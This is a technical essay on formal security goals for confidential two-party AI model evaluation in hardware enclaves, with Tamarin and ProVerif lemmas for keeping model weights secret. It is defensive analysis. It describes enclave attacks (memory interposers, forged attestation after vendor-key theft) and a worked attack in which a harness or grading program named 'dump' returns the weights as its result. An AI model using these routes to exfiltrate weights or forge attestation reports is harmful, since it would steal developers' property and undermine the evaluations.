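# Formal Security Goals for Confidential AI Model Evaluation Between Two Parties

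## The evaluation, the enclave and how a symbolic verifier models them

Confidential AI model evaluation lets two organisations test an AI model without showing each other the material they contribute. The developer owns the model and wants to keep its weights secret. These are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. The evaluator owns the test items, usually prompts and a rule for grading the answers, and wants to keep them secret too. Both parties load their material into a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Software in the enclave runs the test, and only the result leaves the enclave.

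A formal security goal states exactly what one party needs from such a run, as a claim about every possible execution of the protocol, including executions in which an attacker rewrites the messages. An informal goal such as "the weights stay secret" is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody can copy the weights in full or that nobody learns anything about them, and it may hold against outsiders but not against the evaluator. Programs called symbolic verifiers, such as Tamarin and ProVerif, can search for an execution that breaks a formal goal.

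### Two ways to lose a secret

An outside evaluator normally reaches a proprietary model through the developer's interface, so the developer's servers receive every prompt in plain text. The developer may promise, sometimes by contract, not to log the prompts. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) accept that such arrangements have long kept test prompts confidential, but argue that they depend on trust and that a prompt can accidentally end up in a later training run. The test then measures memory as well as ability. They cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination inflated scores, with a larger effect for heavier contamination and larger models.

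The alternative is to give the evaluator a copy of the weights. This is trivial for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. But proprietary weights take a very large investment to produce, and some have dangerous uses. Developers do share them for high-stakes work such as probing a model's internal activations, but mostly with evaluators who have close ties to the developer, some of whom work as its employees. As far as Trask, Messing and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has ever received frontier weights just to protect a benchmark.

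### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, made a first attempt at solving this problem in 2024, with the developer Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a deliberately small experiment. GPT-2, an old, openly available model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, stood in for the institute's private tests. The enclave combined an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor to support this kind of isolation, with AMD's SEV-SNP technology on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

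Each organisation first published a mock of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mocks, and both organisations reviewed the code and signed their approval. The enclave then received the real assets over an encrypted channel, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Almost all of that time went into agreeing on what to run, while moving the assets, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

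The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation, but because both assets were public, it gave little evidence of whether either would trust the method with a real secret. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer with a proprietary design would not accept.

An evaluation involving real secrets took place two years later. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave on Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model first, followed by the Singapore AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts from the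 reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, which targeted harmful content in the Singaporean context.

The machine had one H100 GPU and an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV-SNP. OpenMined's PySyft software handled code submission and approval. In the general design the evaluator receives aggregate metrics, but in AVERI's run its staff received the model's encrypted outputs, then decrypted and graded them. The pilot is evidence that organisations will put real secrets into one enclave, but the technical report contains no scores.

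The evaluation is also weaker evidence of mutual secrecy than the announcement suggests. Trask, Messing and colleagues report that part of Google's inference code stayed closed to inspection, a gap that AVERI knew of and accepted. Outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process takes private signing keys as input. Google supplied both the model and the machine, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report, which is supposed to prove what the enclave is running. AVERI and the Singapore institute got much better protection against accidental leakage than an ordinary interface offers, but their protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to learn their secrets still depended a good deal on Google itself.

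### What each party wants

W stands for the weights, T for the test items and r for the result. H stands for the harness, the code and settings that feed test items to the model and turn its outputs into a result. Informally, the parties want the following.

- The developer wants W to stay secret from the evaluator, from whoever runs the machine, and from outsiders.
- The evaluator wants the same for T, with the developer first among those who must not see it.
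- Both want r to be what the agreed computation produced. Neither the other party nor an outsider should be able to forge or alter it.
- Both want r to belong to a particular model and a particular harness. A developer could otherwise submit a more cautious model than the one it sells, and an evaluator could swap in harsher settings than the ones agreed.
- Both want r to be fresh, that is, to come from this run. A stored copy of last month's good result should not pass.

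Ordinary confidential computing has the same two secrecy goals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper for AI services that run in enclaves, assumes a model owner who wants to hide the weights and a data owner who wants to hide the inputs and outputs. Neither trusts the other or the cloud provider. Each also wants to confirm that it authorised the software handling its secret and that the secret cannot leak.

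The result matters more in an evaluation than in a chat, where the user mostly wants a private answer. An evaluator wants a number that the developer cannot dispute and that a regulator or customer may later have to believe, and a developer whose model has done well wants the same. Integrity, binding and freshness matter because of those later readers. Secrecy guarantees none of these properties, because an enclave could keep W and T hidden and still sign a result from the wrong model.

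### Enclaves, measurements and attestation reports

Both parties' secrets have to be in readable form in the same place, because running a model requires full access to its weights, inputs and outputs. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is still too immature for large models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, so an enclave is the practical substitute.

A compute provider can normally read whatever runs on its machines. It can also run a different program from the one its customer asked for and return invented results. Trask, Messing and colleagues call protection against the first privacy and protection against the second veracity. An enclave uses separate mechanisms to provide them.

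For privacy, the processor creates a new memory-encryption key each time an enclave starts, keeps the key in dedicated hardware, and encrypts everything the enclave writes to main memory. Even the host's operating system kernel cannot read the contents, and the hardware disables debugging features that would let an operator watch or alter the computation. Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protected boundary must include them. The H100 graphics processor has its own isolation and attestation, and the enclave on the main processor sends it encrypted data.

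Veracity depends on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same hash. The measurement, m, is the hash of the software that the enclave loads. In practice there are several such values, because each layer of software hashes the one above it before handing over control, up to the application. Together these values cover the whole stack, and here m stands for all of them.

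The chip then signs an attestation report containing m and some attached data. The hardware vendor publishes certificates for the signing key of each genuine chip, so anyone can confirm that real hardware made the signature. The two most important pieces of attached data are a public key and a nonce. The enclave has just generated the public key, and whoever encrypts a message to it knows that the attested enclave can read the message and the machine around it cannot. The nonce is a random value that the checking party picks and never reuses, so a report that contains it must have been produced after the party picked it.

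On its own, m doesn't show what the software does. If the source code is public and the build is deterministic, anyone can compile the code and check whether it produces the same m. Even then, a matching m only identifies the software as it was loaded. Trask, Messing and colleagues give the example of an enclave that leaves remote login open, so that an administrator could log in after the report was sent and change the program. The measurement would still be correct for the software as loaded, but it would no longer describe the running program. Someone therefore has to read the code and check that it neither leaks data nor lets anyone alter it.

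### Whom the parties must still trust

The parties must trust both the attested code and the hardware vendor. The vendor's key is the root of trust for every report, and the vendor also writes closed firmware that nobody else can rebuild. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that trust in the vendor is bounded for two reasons. The firmware's version is tied to the key that signs the report, so a checker can refuse old versions. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot plant a special copy for one victim. Their overall assumption is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees.

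Recent attacks show that collusion is not the only way to compromise an enclave. TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which researchers disclosed in 2025, both use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the deterministic memory encryption chosen for current server enclaves, in which the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext for as long as the key is unchanged. In TEE.fail, the attacker records ciphertexts as they cross the memory bus and infers secrets from the repetitions. The fix requires new hardware. Trask, Messing and colleagues write that a provider who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data, but this claim is too strong when the attacker has an interposer.

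Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a cheap, simple attack that takes about three minutes and defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. The attacker also has to compromise the operating system kernel, which is a real obstacle for an outsider but not for the machine's operator, who already controls it. *TEE Anchor* observes that a well-guarded data centre resists such attacks better because somebody must install the device. This is reassuring if a neutral third party owns the data centre. In a two-party evaluation, however, the guard may work for the developer, as in the Google pilot, and physical security then protects W but does little for T.

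Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack first gains code execution on the chip's security processor through a flaw in firmware decryption, then exploits weak access control on the chip's fuses to read the secret seed behind its attestation keys. An attacker with such a seed can sign reports about enclaves that do not exist, without needing to look inside a real one.

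A useful security claim has to say which of these failures it survives, and the symbolic model has a standard device for saying so.

### The symbolic model

Ordinary testing does not reveal some protocol flaws because they appear only when somebody malicious takes part. The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol was in print for 17 years before Gavin Lowe found an attack on it. Blanchet (2016) recounts this example in *Modeling and Verifying Security Protocols with the Applied Pi Calculus and ProVerif* and distinguishes two models for proving that a protocol has no such flaw. In the computational model, which cryptographers usually use, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any probabilistic program. In the symbolic model, messages are expressions and cryptography is assumed to be perfect. The computational model is closer to reality, but proofs in the symbolic model are far easier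 to automate.

An expression, or term, records how someone built a message. `h(x)` is the hash of x, `pk(k)` is the public key that belongs to the private key k, and `aenc(x, pk(k))` is x encrypted to that public key. Equations state what anyone can undo. Two are enough for most of what follows:

```
adec(aenc(x, pk(k)), k) = x
verify(sign(x, k), x, pk(k)) = true
```

The first equation lets only a holder of the private key k recover x from the ciphertext. No equation recovers x from `h(x)`, so a hash can never be reversed in this model. Nobody can guess a key or learn part of a secret by exploiting a weak cipher. Each random value is a new name, distinct from all others.

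The attacker controls the network. It is named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who described it in 1983. It can read, block, alter and inject any message, and apply any function to terms it already has. If it has seen `aenc(W, pk(k))`, it can derive W by obtaining k, and this is the only way if W appears nowhere else. Checking secrecy means determining whether the secret is in the set of all terms the attacker could ever derive. That set is infinite because the attacker can build ever larger terms and the parties can run the protocol any number of times.

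Tamarin's *Initial Example*, the first lesson in the tool's manual, shows the method on a two-message protocol. A client picks a random key k and sends it to a server, encrypted to the server's public key. The server decrypts it and sends back the hash `h(k)`. The model represents each step as a rule that consumes some facts about the current state and produces others. A rule can also carry labels, called events, which don't affect the protocol but let security claims refer to what happened in it. When the client receives the hash, its rule records the event `SessKeyC(S, k)`, which means that the client has accepted k as a key shared with server S. A trace is the ordered record of events in one possible execution, across all sessions.

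One further rule belongs to no participant. It takes a server's private key, hands it to the attacker and leaves the event `LtkReveal(S)`. With this key-reveal rule the model covers theft, and the secrecy claim can allow for it:

```
All S k #i #j.  SessKeyC(S, k) @ i  &  K(k) @ j
                ==>  Ex #r. LtkReveal(S) @ r
```

`K(k)` means that the attacker knows k, and the `@` signs give positions in the trace. The whole formula means that if a client has set up k with server S and the attacker knows k, then somebody revealed S's private key. The part after the arrow is the honesty condition, which lists the compromises that would excuse a violation. Without it the claim would be false, because stealing the server's key does expose k. The list must also be narrow, because a condition that allowed too many compromises would make the claim true but useless.

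Tamarin tries to prove a claim by searching backwards for a counterexample. Here, that is a trace with `SessKeyC(S, k)` and `K(k)` but no `LtkReveal(S)`. The attacker could have learned k only by decrypting the ciphertext, which requires the server's private key. The attacker can get that key only through the reveal rule, which records `LtkReveal(S)`, so no counterexample exists. Tamarin finishes this proof in five steps. The lesson also includes a check that beginners tend to skip, which proves that the protocol can run to the end with no key revealed. A model with a typing error may allow no complete run, which would make every secrecy claim about it vacuously true.

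### Tamarin and ProVerif

Tamarin represents a protocol as rules over a bag of facts. It handles protocols whose state keeps changing, so it suits an enclave that moves from booting to waiting to computing. Its proofs cover any number of sessions, but hard ones often require the user to supply intermediate lemmas.

ProVerif, the subject of Blanchet's survey, takes a description in the applied pi calculus, a small language of processes that exchange messages. It translates the description into logical clauses of the form "if the attacker knows these terms, it can learn that one" and searches for a derivation of the secret. It too covers unlimited sessions and usually needs less help. The translation discards some protocol detail, so ProVerif sometimes can neither prove a claim nor produce a genuine attack.

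Neither tool always finishes, because the problem is undecidable for unlimited sessions, meaning no program can settle every case. Both tools check trace properties, which hold or fail on each trace, as the secrecy claim above does. Authentication is usually a trace property too. It requires that whenever one party finishes, the other has already taken part with matching values. Both tools can also prove some equivalence properties, which hold when the attacker cannot tell two versions of a protocol apart.

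An attack found in the symbolic model usually works in practice, because the real attacker can do everything the symbolic one did. A symbolic proof is weaker evidence about the real system. Blanchet warns that a protocol with such a proof may still be broken through an attack on the actual cryptography, a coding error, or a side channel such as timing or power consumption, which even the computational model omits. TEE.fail is a side-channel attack. No verifier would have discovered it, but once the attack is public, a modeller can represent its effect with a reveal rule.

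### The reference protocol

The five goals refer to a short example protocol. It differs from the protocol of the 2026 pilot, in which the parties streamed their material over TLS tunnels, approved code through PySyft and relied on Google's services for attestation. The developer D signs with key kD, and the evaluator E signs with kE. The enclave has private key k. The hardware signs attestation reports with kV, a single key that stands for both the chip's own key and the vendor's certificate. E picks a random value s, called a salt, and `com(T, s)` is a commitment that fixes T without revealing it.

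```
(1) enclave         boots with measurement m, makes k and pk(k)
(2) D -> enclave    nD
    E -> enclave    nE
(3) enclave -> D,E  (m, pk(k), nD, nE), signed with kV
(4) D -> enclave    aenc((W, sign(h(H), kD)), pk(k))
    E -> enclave    aenc((T, s, sign(h(H), kE)), pk(k))
(5) enclave -> D,E  (m, h(W), h(H), com(T,s), nD, nE, r), signed with k
                    where r = eval(W, H, T)
```

The attestation report includes the nonces nD and nE, so each party can see that the report was created after its own nonce. Before sending anything secret, a party checks the vendor's signature, compares m with the value it expects and looks for its nonce. It then encrypts its material to pk(k), together with its signed approval of `h(H)`.

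The harness H is not secret between the parties and reaches the enclave as ordinary input. The enclave hashes H and runs it only if both approvals match that hash. H is kept separate from m because m identifies the general-purpose software that receives the secrets and enforces the approvals, so two evaluations with different harnesses can share the same m. The enclave performs only one run per boot.

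The final signature covers everything a reader of the result might want to know about its origin. It covers a plain hash of the weights but a salted hash of the test items, because test items are easier to guess than weights. Without the secret random salt s, someone who suspected that T was a certain list of questions could hash the list and check for a match.

The model makes three important simplifications. It uses one key pair for both decryption and the enclave's signature, where a careful engineer would use two. It sends r unencrypted, so the attacker learns r, which is acceptable for a published score but not for the raw outputs that AVERI received. It also treats `eval` as a function with no equations, so nobody in the model can derive W or T from r, although a real r may reveal something about both.

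In Tamarin's notation the enclave's reporting step looks like this:

```
rule Enclave_Report:
  let body = <$m, pk(~k), nD, nE>
  in
  [ Booted($m, ~k), !VendorKey(~kV), In(nD), In(nE) ]
--[ Report($m, pk(~k), nD, nE) ]->
  [ Waiting($m, ~k, nD, nE), Out(<body, sign(body, ~kV)>) ]
```

As Tamarin's *Model Specification using Rules* explains, `In` is a message from the attacker-controlled network and `Out` is a message to it, a tilde marks a fresh random value, a dollar sign marks a public value, and an exclamation mark makes a fact permanent. `Booted` has no exclamation mark, so the rule uses it up, and the enclave cannot report twice from one boot. `Waiting` stores the nonces until W and T arrive. Since m can be any public value, the attacker may also boot enclaves with software it chooses.

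The other steps carry events in the same manner.

| Event | What has happened |
|---|---|
| `Boot(m, pk(k))` | An enclave has started software with measurement m and made its key pair |
| `Report(m, pk(k), nD, nE)` | The hardware has signed an attestation report |
| `DevSend(W, h(H), m, pk(k), nD, nE)` | The developer has accepted a report and sent the weights |
| `EvalSend(T, s, h(H), m, pk(k), nD, nE)` | The evaluator has accepted a report and sent the test items |
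| `Run(m, pk(k), W, H, T, s, nD, nE, r)` | The enclave has computed r and signed it |
| `Accept(A, m, pk(k), w, h(H), c, nD, nE, r)` | Party A has checked the signed result and accepted it, with w in the place of h(W) and c in the place of com(T,s) |
| `RevealVendor()` | The attacker has obtained kV |
| `RevealEnclave(m, pk(k))` | The attacker has obtained the private key of one enclave |
| `RevealParty(A)` | The attacker has obtained A's signing key and can act as A |

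`Accept` uses the letters w and c because neither party can check every field. The evaluator has never seen W and cannot recompute its hash. The developer likewise has never seen T and cannot recompute the commitment to it.

`RevealEnclave` models both a stolen key and bad attested code, since a program that leaks k gives the attacker everything the parties encrypted to the enclave. `RevealParty` matters more here than in most protocol models. A textbook key exchange assumes two honest parties on a hostile network, so a claim can exclude violations in which either party is corrupt. In a confidential evaluation, each party also needs protection from the other. A secrecy claim for W that lapses whenever `RevealParty(E)` occurs protects the developer from everyone except the evaluator, the party the developer is most concerned about.

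Every goal has to mention `RevealVendor`, as a short trace shows. Suppose an attacker has extracted kV, which the attacks on Intel and AMD hardware make conceivable. The developer sends nD. The attacker intercepts it, makes a key pair with private key a, and signs `(m, pk(a), nD, nE)` with kV, copying m from the public documentation. The signature verifies, the measurement is the expected one and the nonce is correct, so the developer encrypts W to `pk(a)` and the attacker decrypts it. The trace is `RevealVendor()`, then `DevSend(W, h(H), m, pk(a), nD, nE)`, then `K(W)`, with no `Boot` event for `pk(a)` because no enclave was ever running. The developer made every check that the protocol allows, so a secrecy claim for W would be false if it did not list `RevealVendor` as an exception.

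## Secrecy of the model weights

A developer's most basic security goal is to prevent an attacker from obtaining a full copy of W. Reachability secrecy formalizes this goal by requiring that no execution reaches a state in which the attacker can derive the whole term W. An attacker who has `h(W)`, a result computed from W, or half of the weights has not violated it. This is much weaker than requiring that nobody learns anything about W, but it covers the worst loss the developer faces, which is theft of the complete weights.

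### Whose dishonesty the claim must cover

Tamarin Prover's *Property Specification*, a chapter of the tool's manual, offers a template for secrecy claims. The step that sends a secret x carries the label `Secret(x)`, and also a label `Honest(B)` for each party B whose honesty the claim assumes. Slightly rearranged, the template is:

```
All x #i #j.  Secret(x) @ i  &  K(x) @ j
              ==>  Ex B #r. Reveal(B) @ r  &  Honest(B) @ i
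```

`All` means "for every", `&` means "and", `==>` means "implies" and `Ex` means "there is". A `#` marks a variable that stands for a position in the trace. The formula means that, for every value x and all positions i and j, if a party marked x as secret at i and the attacker knows x at j, then there is a party B who was assumed to be honest in the step at i and whose key the attacker obtained at some position r.

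In the manual's worked example, A sends B a random value encrypted with B's public key, and A's step labels both A and B as honest. This suits two parties who trust each other but communicate over a hostile network. B is the intended recipient, so no protocol could keep the value secret if B were corrupt.

The evaluator is not an intended recipient of W. If the developer's sending step were labeled with `Honest('D')` and `Honest('E')`, as in the example, the template would exempt every trace that contains `RevealParty('E')`. Tamarin would then prove the secrecy claim even for a protocol in which the developer encrypts W with the evaluator's public key.

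The formula itself is fine; the trouble comes from the choice of labels. It is reasonable to make a developer rely on its own security, on the root of attestation and on the enclave, and on nobody else. The claim for W then becomes:

```
lemma secrecy_W:
  "All W h1 m pk1 nD nE #i #j.
      DevSend(W, h1, m, pk1, nD, nE) @ i  &  K(W) @ j
   ==> (Ex #r. RevealVendor() @ r)
     | (Ex #r. RevealParty('D') @ r)
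     | (Ex h2 pk2 n1 n2 #s #r.
            DevSend(W, h2, 'mOK', pk2, n1, n2) @ s
          & RevealEnclave('mOK', pk2) @ r)"
```

The bar `|` means "or", and quotation marks enclose fixed public values. `'D'` is the developer's name, and `'mOK'` is the one measurement the developer trusts. The formula means that if the developer has sent W to an enclave and the attacker knows W, then the attacker obtained the vendor's key, the developer's key, or the private key of some trusted enclave to which the developer sent W.

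Because `RevealParty('E')` is not on the list, the claim must hold even if the attacker acts as the evaluator in every session. The attacker also acts as the host. This needs no extra rule because the attacker already controls the network and chooses which software to boot. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same attacker in its ProVerif model of AEGIS, an enclave that relays traffic between AI agents and model providers. The host in that model controls every channel, runs its own client sessions, and can obtain a signed attestation for any software except the version the client expects.

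An easy mistake in the enclave clause is to write the variable `m` where the lemma has the constant `'mOK'`. Suppose a developer forgets to compare measurements and sends W to an enclave running the attacker's software. The attacker takes that enclave's key, and the trace records `RevealEnclave` with the bad measurement. A clause with `m` would treat this as an allowed compromise, so Tamarin would not report the attack that it reports when the clause uses `'mOK'`.

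The other mistake is to make an exception only for a compromise of the enclave used in the current session. Many protocol models deal with session keys, which are new each time, but a developer sends the same W to many evaluations. An attacker who broke the enclave used in last year's evaluation also has this year's weights, so a claim that excepted only this year's enclave would be false. The clause therefore covers every trusted enclave that ever received W, and each additional enclave is another way for the weights to leak. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves. It notes that repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware lets readers choose which attestation to believe, but that a single broken enclave is then enough to leak the model.

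ProVerif expresses the same claim as a query:

```
free W: bitstring [private].

query h2: bitstring, pk2: pkey, n1: bitstring, n2: bitstring;
  attacker(W) ==> event(RevealVendor)
    || event(RevealParty(D))
    || (event(DevSend(W, h2, mOK, pk2, n1, n2))
        && event(RevealEnclave(mOK, pk2))).
```

The first line declares W as one fixed value that the attacker does not have at the start, so every session uses the same weights. `attacker(W)` means that the attacker can derive W, `||` means "or" and `&&` means "and". The names before the semicolon are variables with their types. The tool's manual, *ProVerif 2.05* (Blanchet, Smyth and colleagues, 2023), introduces secrecy with the shorter form `query attacker(W).`, which allows no exceptions and would fail if the model let anyone steal the enclave's key. In the output for the short form, "not attacker(W) is true" means that W stays secret.

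Neither tool checks that an enclave is secure. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) states this for its own Tamarin model, which relies on Tamarin's assumption that a participant follows its rules for the integrity of the enclave's execution. The analysis can therefore represent a hardware flaw or a bug in the attested software only through `RevealEnclave`. The claim also does not specify whose machine the enclave runs on, which is a question of binding.

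### A harness that returns the weights

Up to now `eval` has had no equations, so the attacker could not recover W from r whatever the harness did. That assumes away the evaluator's most obvious attack. The harness is code, and code that can read the weights can also return them. Call such a harness `dump` and give it an equation:

```
eval(W, dump, T) = W
```

The following attack applies to a weaker version of the reference protocol, in which the developer sends `aenc(W, pk(k))` without a signed approval and the enclave runs any harness that the evaluator has approved.

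1. A genuine enclave boots with the trusted software, and the hardware signs its report. The trace records `Boot('mOK', pk(k))` and `Report('mOK', pk(k), nD, nE)`.
2. The developer checks the signature, the measurement and the nonce. All are correct, so it sends W, expecting the enclave to run H. The trace records `DevSend(W, h(H), 'mOK', pk(k), nD, nE)`.
3. The attacker acts as the evaluator, which the model records as `RevealParty('E')`. It submits `dump`, an approval of `dump` and some meaningless test items.
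4. The enclave computes `eval(W, dump, T)`, which equals W, signs it as the result and sends it out.
5. The attacker reads the result, so `K(W)` holds.

The attacker needed no key belonging to the vendor, the enclave or the developer. The measurement was correct because m identifies the general-purpose software and does not cover the harness. So `secrecy_W` is false for this protocol, but the manual's template with `Honest('E')` is still true because step 3 meets the exception that the template allows.

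The reference protocol blocks the attack by requiring the developer's signature on `h(H)`. This check has its own formal claim:

```
DevSend(W, h1, m, pk1, nD, nE) @ i
  & Run(m, pk1, W, H, T, s, n1, n2, r) @ j   ==>   h1 = h(H)
```

In words, if the developer sent W to an enclave and that enclave ran a harness on W, then it was the harness that the developer had approved. The full lemma also needs the exceptions of `secrecy_W`. It is an agreement claim, one that requires two participants to have matching values, and the secrecy of W depends on it. Strong encryption and a correct attestation report do not protect the weights if the developer expects one harness and the enclave runs another. (Tamarin does not allow a lemma to mention function symbols that appear in equations, so neither claim can name `eval` or `dump`. This is one reason for `Run` to record r as a separate value.)

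Xie and colleagues found the same dependence by experiment. They re-ran all their queries on six versions of AEGIS, each with one check removed. Removing the enclave's channel key from the attestation broke both the agreement claims and the secrecy of the client's text, while removing the nonce broke agreement but not secrecy. The method also works well for W, where a modeller can delete the developer's approval, run the verifier again and confirm that `secrecy_W` now fails. A secrecy claim that still holds after the deletion, as the manual's template does, does not test the approval.

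The agreement has to cover W and H together. A developer might approve a harness that exports the weights of a model it has already published, but it would not want that approval to apply to a secret model. In the reference protocol, the approval travels in the same ciphertext as W, so an attacker who lacks W cannot attach a different approval to it. The developer's line in `secrecy_W` is therefore more permissive than this protocol needs, because a thief with kD can sign `h(dump)` but cannot attach the signature to the developer's weights. Other designs do need the line. In the PySyft procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, each party uploads its assets first and approves the code afterwards in a separate message. Someone who could send approvals in the developer's name might then approve `dump` for weights already in the enclave.

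Some published designs have no such approval. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (Sabanic, Misono et al., 2025) presents Hacher, which runs short cloud functions in isolated compartments. The company that supplies a function checks the attestation, then sends its private key and a list of permitted function measurements. Hacher's threat model assumes that functions do not leak data on purpose. This is reasonable for Hacher because users trust the company that wrote the function, but in a two-party evaluation the author of the harness may be the attacker.

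The omission is harder to defend in *Attestable Audits*, which has the same two distrustful parties as the reference protocol. The auditor shares the audit code with a regulator but not with the model's owner. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox and publishes a single aggregated result. Schnabl and colleagues base their confidentiality argument on temporary keys, encrypted memory and isolation, none of which prevents the audit code from returning W as its result. The sandbox only protects the enclave's logic from the code. The model's owner therefore depends on the regulator to have rejected anything like `dump`, so the honesty condition should include the regulator.

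Even with the approval in place, the developer has to recognise a bad harness. If the formal model lets the developer sign any H that arrives from the network, the developer can sign `dump`, and then agreement still holds but the secrecy of W is lost. A useful formal model restricts the developer to a list of reviewed harnesses, and the proof assumes that the review was competent. Xie and colleagues remark that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is benign, and a signature on the code's hash has the same limitation.

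Review gets harder when the test items themselves contain code. An evaluator's secret material usually includes a rule for grading the answers, and that rule may be a program. Suppose the approved harness, `interp`, runs whatever program comes with the test items:

```
eval(W, interp, (dump, T)) = W
```

The developer has read and approved `interp`, but the evaluator has hidden `dump` in the test items, which the developer cannot see. The agreement claim still holds. To prevent this attack, the developer should approve only a harness that gives the grading program the model's answers and no access to the weights.

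Trask and colleagues propose an allow-list for cases where a party wants to redact some of its code. The hidden parts may call only functions that make no network connection and, for the evaluator's code, leak no intellectual property. A program can check the first condition, but `dump` satisfies it because it releases the weights through the result, not over the network. The secrecy of W depends on the second condition, which is much harder to check function by function because ordinary array operations are enough to copy weights into an output.

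### Keys stolen after the run

An attacker can record ciphertexts now and try to get the key later. Forward secrecy means that W stays secret even if the attacker obtains keys after the run. The Tamarin manual's version adds `r < i` to the template, so the property allows the attacker to learn the value only if a key was stolen before the step that marked the value as secret.

For W this compares the theft with the wrong step, again because the developer reuses the weights. Suppose an attacker steals kV after one evaluation, and the developer later sends W to an enclave that the attacker has forged. The first evaluation was sound, yet the attacker now has the weights that it used. The vendor clause should therefore ask whether the theft came before any occasion on which the developer sent W:

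```
(Ex h2 m2 pk2 n1 n2 #s #r.
     DevSend(W, h2, m2, pk2, n1, n2) @ s  &  RevealVendor() @ r  &  r < s)
```

The enclave clause must likewise ignore any theft that comes after that enclave's `Run`. The reference protocol then fares differently for each key.

| Key the attacker obtains | Theft before the developer sends W | Theft after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's key kV | W is lost, because the attacker can forge a report for its own key | W is safe unless the developer sends it again |
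| Enclave's key k | W is lost | W is lost, because k opens the recorded ciphertext |
| Developer's key kD | W is safe | W is safe |
| Evaluator's key kE | W is safe if the enclave enforces the developer's approval | W is safe |

So the protocol has forward secrecy if signing keys are stolen, but not if k is stolen. Blanchet and colleagues show the same difference in a small client-server handshake. Earlier secrets stay safe if the server's signing key leaks later, but if the client's decryption key leaks, the attacker can decrypt earlier sessions.

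How much this matters depends on whether the enclave erases k. The key exists for one boot only and can't be stolen once it is erased. A modeller can represent erasure by letting the attacker take k only while the enclave's state fact, `Booted` or `Waiting`, still exists. The final step uses up that fact, so no theft can follow the run and forward secrecy holds. But a dishonest evaluator can delay the run indefinitely by withholding T, while W stays in the enclave's memory. The enclave therefore needs a time limit, after which it erases everything and stops. Using one key pair to both decrypt the inputs and sign the result is a simplification. Two pairs would be safer, because the enclave could erase the decryption key as soon as W and T had arrived.

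Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another way to deliver the weights, but it has worse forward secrecy. The owner keeps W in cloud storage, encrypted under a data key. A key-management service checks the enclave's attestation and then sends it the data key, encrypted to the enclave's temporary public key. Erasing the temporary key adds little protection, because the data key remains after every enclave shuts down and can decrypt any copy of the stored file. In their example, an attacker takes over the owner's administrator account, edits the service's access policy and decrypts the weights. For this design, the honesty condition must list compromise of the key service at any time.

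### Losing part of the model

If W is a single name, the formal model cannot express an attacker learning only half of the weights. The modeller can instead make W a pair, `(W1, W2)`, and add a harness that returns W1. The attacker then learns W1 but cannot build the pair, so `secrecy_W` still holds even though half of the weights have leaked. Blanchet and colleagues make the same point about pairs in general. Catching the leak requires a separate secrecy claim for each part, with the same honesty condition. The modeller should choose the parts according to what the developer values. If the developer has fine-tuned a public model, the base weights are not secret and the claim should cover the changes.

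Splitting W does not cover compressed copies. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. In the symbolic model it is a function `q`, and no equation recovers W from `q(W)`. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits per weight and scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 58.9% for the 16-bit version. A thief with the 4-bit copy would have most of what the developer wanted to protect, but `secrecy_W` would still be true. So `q(W)` needs its own secrecy claim, as does any other derived copy worth stealing. A list of such copies is never complete, which is one argument for strong secrecy, the claim that the attacker cannot tell one W from another.

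The architecture and the inference code are not part of W, so leaking them does not violate the claim either. A developer who wants them secret should send them as separate terms in the same ciphertext and state a claim for each. They cannot go into the measured software, because the other parties must be able to inspect that software, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that reverse-engineering would expose any secret in the enclave image. Inference code is harder to keep secret because the evaluator wants to read it to be sure that it does not leak T. With the redaction scheme of Trask and colleagues, the developer shows most of the code and hides the rest, and the enclave certifies that the hidden part calls only permitted functions. The secrecy claim should then cover only the hidden part.

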